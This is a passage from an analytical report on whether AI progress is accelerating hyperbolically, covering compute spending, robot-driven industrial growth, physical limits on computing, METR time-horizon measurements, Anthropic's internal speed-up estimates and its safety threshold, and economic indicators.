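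Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, only 37 per cent more than in 2026. If computing per dollar improves at its usual rate, that would buy about 1.8 times as much computing power as in 2026, so even the current exponential growth would slow down unless other buyers made up the difference.

Leading developers could expand faster than the world's stock of compute for a while by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's compute quadruple their holdings every year while the world's stock triples, giving them about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, growing fourfold a year would require the whole industry to triple its spending annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

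The weakest assumption in the table is that computing per dollar keeps improving at its old rate. If AI-designed chips doubled computing per dollar every year, spending would need to grow by only 25 per cent a year to maintain the exponential trend. It would reach about $1.8 trillion in 2030, less than 5 per cent of projected US output. The chip-design loop could therefore sustain hardware growth for much longer than investment alone. Better software could also keep raising effective compute even if spending on chips stopped growing.

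### Robots that build factories

Every limit so far depends on people doing the physical work and on an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. AI might change both. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, AI automates physical production in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, telling them what to do and how to do it.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories.
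3. Very small machines build things almost atom by atom, within the limits of physics.

The first stage needs no new machines. A forum version of *The industrial explosion* suggests that AI guidance could make workers about twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that people who lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these effects would increase output roughly tenfold, though the article's authors are uncertain about the size of each one. This gain would happen only once. If chip production rose tenfold, that would equal about two and a half years of growth at the present pace.

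Growth becomes self-sustaining only in the second stage. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast that growth could be from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. These tables show how much steel, machinery and electricity each industry needs for a given output. The article estimates that if labour were free and plentiful, the economy could produce a second copy of its own equipment in about a year, whereas physical output now takes decades to double.

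Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post AGI growth* argues that the economy would double every year even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier. Builders would also prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure, since a factory designed to last fifty years makes little sense if the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten.

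Annual doubling is slower than the present growth in chip sales, so robots would not make the chip stock grow faster at first, but they could keep its growth from slowing. If the economy doubled every year and spent a constant share of its output on computing, while computing per dollar improved 1.32-fold a year, the amount of computing added each year would grow about 2.6-fold annually. This is almost exactly the rate since 2024, and sustaining it would no longer require a rising share of output.

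Annual doubling is also exponential. Hyperbolic growth would require each generation of robots and factories to copy itself faster than the one before. Forethought thinks this could happen, and that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Some organisms, such as bacteria, already copy themselves that quickly, so physics allows it. But nobody has designed a machine that can reproduce an entire industrial economy, including its chip production, at that speed.

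According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output doubles about every three years, averaged across all types, and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise, but at 500,000 a year it would take about 25 years to build as many humanoids as there are manufacturing workers in the United States.

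Input-output tables describe the economy as a whole, so averages based on them may also obscure the slowest industries. Adding compute requires chip factories, which are among the hardest things to build. If an automated economy could copy its steelworks in six months but needed three years to copy a chip factory, the slower pace would limit growth in the chip stock once existing factories were full. Sufficiently skilled AI might find simpler ways to make chips, but today's tables can't be used to estimate how long that new technology would take to develop.

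Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly at first. The industrial explosion is therefore unlikely to contribute much to a hard take-off lasting days or months, unless the take-off begins in a world that already has a large robot industry. It matters more after the take-off, because it could let growth continue for many more doublings once software has reached its limits.

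### Physical ceilings

An automated economy would eventually run into limits that no factory can remove. Each operation of a computer uses some energy, so its speed can't exceed

operations per second = power ÷ energy per operation

If available power is finite and every operation requires at least some fixed, nonzero amount of energy, physical compute has a ceiling, so a curve that reaches infinity cannot describe its growth for long.

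In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This sets the minimum energy for ordinary computers, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased at room temperature.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. An H100 draws 700 watts and can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so each operation takes 3.5 × 10^−13 joules. This is about 120 million times the bound for a single bit. The room for improvement is smaller than that because each operation erases many bits. If each erases a hundred, chips could become about 1.2 million times as efficient, which is 20 doublings. At the rates Epoch AI reports, that would take 40 to 55 years.

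Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which could run every step backwards, would erase almost nothing and could in principle use less energy. In practice it would have to run slowly to waste so little, and it would still have to erase information whenever it corrected an error. Quantum mechanics also limits the speed of any computer. A system with energy E can pass through at most about 4E/h distinct states a second, where h is Planck's constant. For a kilogram of matter with all its mass counted as energy, the limit is about 5 × 10^50 states a second.

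Waste heat would become a problem much sooner. Computers turn practically all the electricity they use into heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and if nuclear-powered computers released heat equal to 1 per cent of that, they would warm the planet nearly as strongly as all human changes to the atmosphere have so far. Solar panels on the ground would avoid most of this extra heating, because most of the sunlight they use would have become heat anyway, but they need land. In space, heat can escape only as radiation. A surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so each gigawatt of computing needs roughly two square kilometres of radiator.

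Exponential growth would reach these limits within a human lifetime. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can perform about 4 × 10^22 operations a second. Suppose each operation uses only the minimum energy needed to erase a hundred bits, and computers release heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. They could then perform about 4 × 10^33 operations a second, a level that growth of 2.5-fold a year would reach in about 28 years. Computers that used the Sun's entire output at the same efficiency could perform about 10^45 operations a second, which the same growth rate would reach after another 29 years.

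On the hyperbola with p = 1.2, starting with a nine-month doubling, computing reaches both ceilings in less than six years. The computers use all the power of the Sun less than two weeks after they overheat the Earth. No construction project could follow that last part of the curve, even with perfect robots, because moving the materials into place would take more than two weeks.

The speed of light limits how fast computing resources can grow beyond the solar system. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so nothing built there could contribute to computing here for more than eight years after the first machines set out. A civilisation that expanded in every direction at nearly the speed of light would reach a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it began expanding. If stars are spread fairly evenly, its resources would also grow as the cube of time, as they do when p = 2/3.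 Each doubling would take at least 1.26 times as long as the one before, so growth would eventually be slower than any exponential.

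## What measurements of AI progress show

To find out whether AI progress has already begun to follow a hyperbola, researchers have to measure how the growth rate changes as AI improves. Physical limits would eventually stop hyperbolic growth, but they aren't evidence of whether it has begun.

### The slope test

If dA/dt = kA^p, the growth rate is kA^(p − 1). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

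log(growth rate) = log k + (p − 1) × log A

Plotting the growth rate against the level, A, with logarithmic scales on both axes therefore gives a straight line with a slope of p − 1. The slope is zero for exponential growth and positive for hyperbolic growth. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as growth in which this slope stays above zero however far AI advances, while physical compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

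A small slope is hard to detect early on. With p = 1.2, the growth rate rises by only 15 per cent each time A doubles. If measurements of the growth rate are typically off by 30 per cent, two measurements would have to be more than five doublings apart before the difference between them clearly exceeded the errors. On the earlier hyperbola whose first doubling takes a year, five doublings take almost four years, or half the time until the blow-up. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to efficiency research, 1.07, would be even harder to confirm this way, because each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5 per cent.

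Growth rates can also rise without any feedback. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it increased. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.4-fold and 8-fold in the next three. Both companies grow exponentially throughout, and the total never grows faster than tenfold a year.

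Even a clear slope couldn't confirm a blow-up, because it would describe only the range measured. Ord would count it as limited evidence, and would also want to know whether the slope is changing and how much shorter the generation time can get. The outcome depends on tiny differences near the threshold, but measurements of AI capability are rough. If p were 1.01, the growth rate would rise by 0.7 per cent with each doubling, which no existing measure of AI could detect.

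### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizons are the most widely used series for this purpose. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the success rate on software tasks to how long the tasks take people. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50 per cent. The model usually finishes tasks of that length much faster than people do.

The table gives doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) for the original and enlarged sets of tasks. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, shown where METR gives them.

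| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Each later starting date gives a shorter doubling time, as it would under hyperbolic growth. But the periods overlap, and changing the tasks lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. As a result, the estimated growth rate since 2023 rose by about a quarter, more than one doubling would add with p = 1.2. The confidence interval for the doubling time over the same period, 107 to 161 days, is wide enough to hide the effect of three such doublings.

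METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. These data end before most of the apparent acceleration. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon's doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He concluded that progress had probably sped up, but not by much.

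Adding one more model can change any estimated slope considerably. Understanding AI lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Interval | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to December 2024 | 4 to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
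| August 2025 to February 2026 | 3 to 12 hours | 3.0 months |

Comparing the first and last intervals gives a slope of about 0.22, so p is about 1.2 and the hyperbola reaches infinity in mid-2027. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 6 hours instead of 12, the slope is only about 0.02 and the growth is practically exponential. If it was 24 hours, the slope is 0.31 and the hyperbola reaches infinity by September 2026. Errors of this size are quite possible, since METR's confidence interval for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 ran from less than 3 hours to more than 12.

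How much AI progress appears to accelerate also depends on how task difficulty is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a given percentage increase in task length always adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the tenfold gain between GPT-4 and o1 fell in this easy range. Correcting for difficulty would shrink that early gain and so probably make the later acceleration look larger.

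### Running out of long tasks

The measurements have become least reliable just when they matter most. In May 2026, when METR published results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its 228 tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

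In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The results were consistent with roughly the existing trend, but could hardly have shown how far above it a model was. In September, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and described it as a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). METR based this judgment partly on one training-speed task and partly on information from Anthropic.

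METR extended the series in November 2026, adding tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review account, reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

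Results were worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though two of them had the highest scores on its index of general capability. Models can therefore improve rapidly on tasks with checkable answers while improving more slowly on others. If research needs both kinds of work, slower progress on one could limit the whole.

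### When infinity is harmless

A time horizon could go to infinity without AI becoming infinitely capable. If a model's odds of success equal its time horizon divided by the length of the task, a 10-hour horizon gives it odds of 10 to 1 on a one-hour task, or a 91 per cent success rate. A horizon of 100 hours raises the rate to 99 per cent, and 1,000 hours to 99.9 per cent. Each further tenfold increase removes about nine-tenths of the remaining failures.

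Time horizons, like the mean time between failures, can approach infinity because errors are approaching zero. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable, at any length, on the kinds of task in METR's collection. The model might still be poor at learning on the job or at thinking of original ideas. Another model could be better at the same kinds of task, by solving harder ones or using much less compute.

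For the same reason, hyperbolic growth in time horizons would be weak evidence of a feedback loop that keeps getting faster. A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how quickly AI developers can produce the next system. By Ord's theorem, a blow-up depends on the time needed to produce each new system shrinking towards zero. Ord therefore considers time horizons useful for tracking what AI can do, but a poor measure for detecting a blow-up.

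### Anthropic's faster progress

METR also looked for acceleration inside Anthropic. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic might have understated its earlier models' scores,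 or it might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

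The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so the redactions don't suggest that Anthropic chose the result, but outsiders have to rely on a benchmark index and METR's judgement.

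Several curves fit a change from one average growth rate to another. Progress could have jumped to a faster exponential in October 2025 or been accelerating all along. Under hyperbolic growth, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls linearly with time, so two average rates are enough to calculate when a hyperbola would reach infinity. The next table gives these dates for METR's different estimates, assuming that the index behaves like the logarithm of effective compute.

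| Recent pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Blow-up date, if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative analysis) | 2039 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | Mid-2029 |
| 1.5 times (low end of the main interval) | Late 2028 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | September 2027 |
| 2.8 times (high end of the main interval) | Early 2027 |

These dates assume that growth is hyperbolic, which the data would have to establish, so they are not forecasts. A faster exponential fits the same averages and never reaches infinity. Under the main estimate, the hyperbola implies that progress was about 1.4 times as fast in the second half of the past year as in the first half. The figure for the whole year is uncertain by almost a factor of two, so a difference of that size could easily go unnoticed.

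The curves soon separate, however. If progress followed the hyperbola, it would be about four times as fast from October 2026 to April 2027 as in the original period, compared with 1.9 times as fast if it followed the exponential. Measurements of a few more AI models could therefore be strong evidence against this hyperbola, but they would be much weaker evidence against one with a later blow-up date.

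*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule this out. The estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 as Anthropic added newer internal models. This makes continuing acceleration more plausible, but the increase is small compared with the uncertainty, and any faults in the index also affect the internal scores.

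### What it takes to stay twice as fast

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress when the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast when software used to contribute two-thirds. Researchers also need compute for experiments. When labour and compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

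The labour also has to keep growing. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a fixed amount of AI help would raise the growth rate only for a while. In Jones's equation, keeping software progress at twice its old rate requires research effort to grow at twice its old rate. If effort had been growing 2.4-fold a year, it would have to grow 5.8-fold. Hiring more people can't supply this, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to sustain the faster exponential growth.

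Cotra estimates that AI may now be multiplying Anthropic's research labour by about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally. For growth to be hyperbolic, this gain would have to keep rising. Her subtitle says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But the evidence that it will compound is weaker than the evidence that progress has sped up, since a company could automate much of its work in one round and then find the rest much harder to automate.

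Her calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal initial weights, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of software research, which is less than the 2.5- to threefold increase she derives. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its main cause, a lack of compute for experiments probably hasn't restricted research that tightly so far.

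### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI, rather than faster growth in compute, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but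 considers it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that observed progress had already met the threshold.

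Anthropic's statement adds no new measurement to the slope test. It shows that people with access to the unpublished data expect faster progress, which deserves some weight, but an expected doubling of the pace fits either a faster exponential or a hyperbola. Acting on expectations still makes sense for a safety policy, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

### Diminishing returns and the choice of axes

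In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion that AI progress shows diminishing returns rather than acceleration. The main objection is that the same results can show diminishing, constant or increasing returns depending on the choice of axes.

In Ho and colleagues' results for Llama models, the shape of the curve depends on both the measure of progress and the scale of the compute axis. The capability score flattens quickly when plotted against training compute on an ordinary scale, but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon curves upwards on the same logarithmic scale.

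None of these graphs is a test of hyperbolic growth, because none has a time axis. They show how much capability a developer gets for a given amount of compute, but hyperbolic growth depends on how quickly AI helps produce the next gain. As with Thorstad's examples, diminishing returns are evidence against an explosion only if research gets harder faster than the supply of AI researchers grows.

### Signs in the wider economy

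In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used economic statistics to examine whether computing and AI were about to cause a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth. He reasoned that this would happen if cheap information could easily replace other inputs. Productivity growth should then speed up, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital, including computers and software, instead of to workers.

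Most of his tests were negative. A few indicators were moving toward the levels he associated with a singularity, but at the trends of the time they would have taken about a century to get there. His data predates the current generation of AI, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American non-farm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent in a year. That is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years, so productivity growth is not accelerating. Labour's share of income, however, has fallen, as Nordhaus's test requires. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

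The share of gross domestic income paid to employees is weak evidence by itself. Some of the rest goes to the self-employed, taxes on production and replacing worn-out equipment, rather than to capital owners. Labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as greater market power among large companies. A singularity of the kind Nordhaus modelled would need the share to keep falling while productivity growth rose. The share has fallen, but productivity growth hasn't risen.

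An acceleration in AI research would probably appear late in economic data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, slow tasks can keep growth close to normal for decades while machines improve. Ordinary productivity figures are therefore good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy, but they provide little evidence about whether software research at a few companies is accelerating.

### Data that would separate the curves

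The most useful data would show how efficiency changes at a fixed level of performance. Researchers would choose a demanding set of tasks and record each year how much compute developers needed to reach the same result. The compute needed would halve at regular intervals under exponential growth and at ever shorter ones under hyperbolic growth. This method doesn't require tasks of unlimited length or agreement on what a point on a capability index is worth. But once models can do a task easily, further efficiency gains on it may be weak evidence of progress at the frontier, so researchers would need to track several levels of difficulty at once.

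The available figures are far from good enough. Tadepalli found that published estimates differed most on efficiency, by about a factor of ten, and that efficiency was also the input that affected his results most. Separate efficiency figures for training and running models would help, because a company that can train models with less compute can't necessarily run more AI researchers on the same chips.

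Data on research inputs would show what caused a change in pace. If efficiency starts to improve twice as fast because a company has doubled the growth rate of its staff and experimental compute, the acceleration will end when spending levels off. If those inputs have kept to their old trends, AI labour is a more likely cause. Kwa (2026) tries to estimate AI's contribution from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as good and as concise as before, then under all the economic models he considers, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and Cotra infers a much larger gain, roughly tenfold. Records of which tasks AI does, how much compute it uses and how long people spend correcting it would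 narrow the gap between these estimates.

Data on generation times inside AI companies could help distinguish a blow-up from other kinds of acceleration, because a blow-up requires generation times to keep falling while each generation brings similar gains. Release dates are a poor substitute, because companies use models internally before releasing them. If successive generation times were 180, 150, 125 and 104 days, with similar gains each time, growth would be following a hyperbola over that range. If they stopped falling at 100 days while the gains per generation stayed the same, growth would have returned to an exponential, even if monthly progress was several times faster than in 2025.

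Only AI companies have most of these records. Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models, so outside evaluators can examine such information. If companies published it as an index, with each quarter's figures given relative to a fixed starting quarter, others could run the slope test without learning the methods behind the gains. The index would still show competitors how quickly a company was improving.
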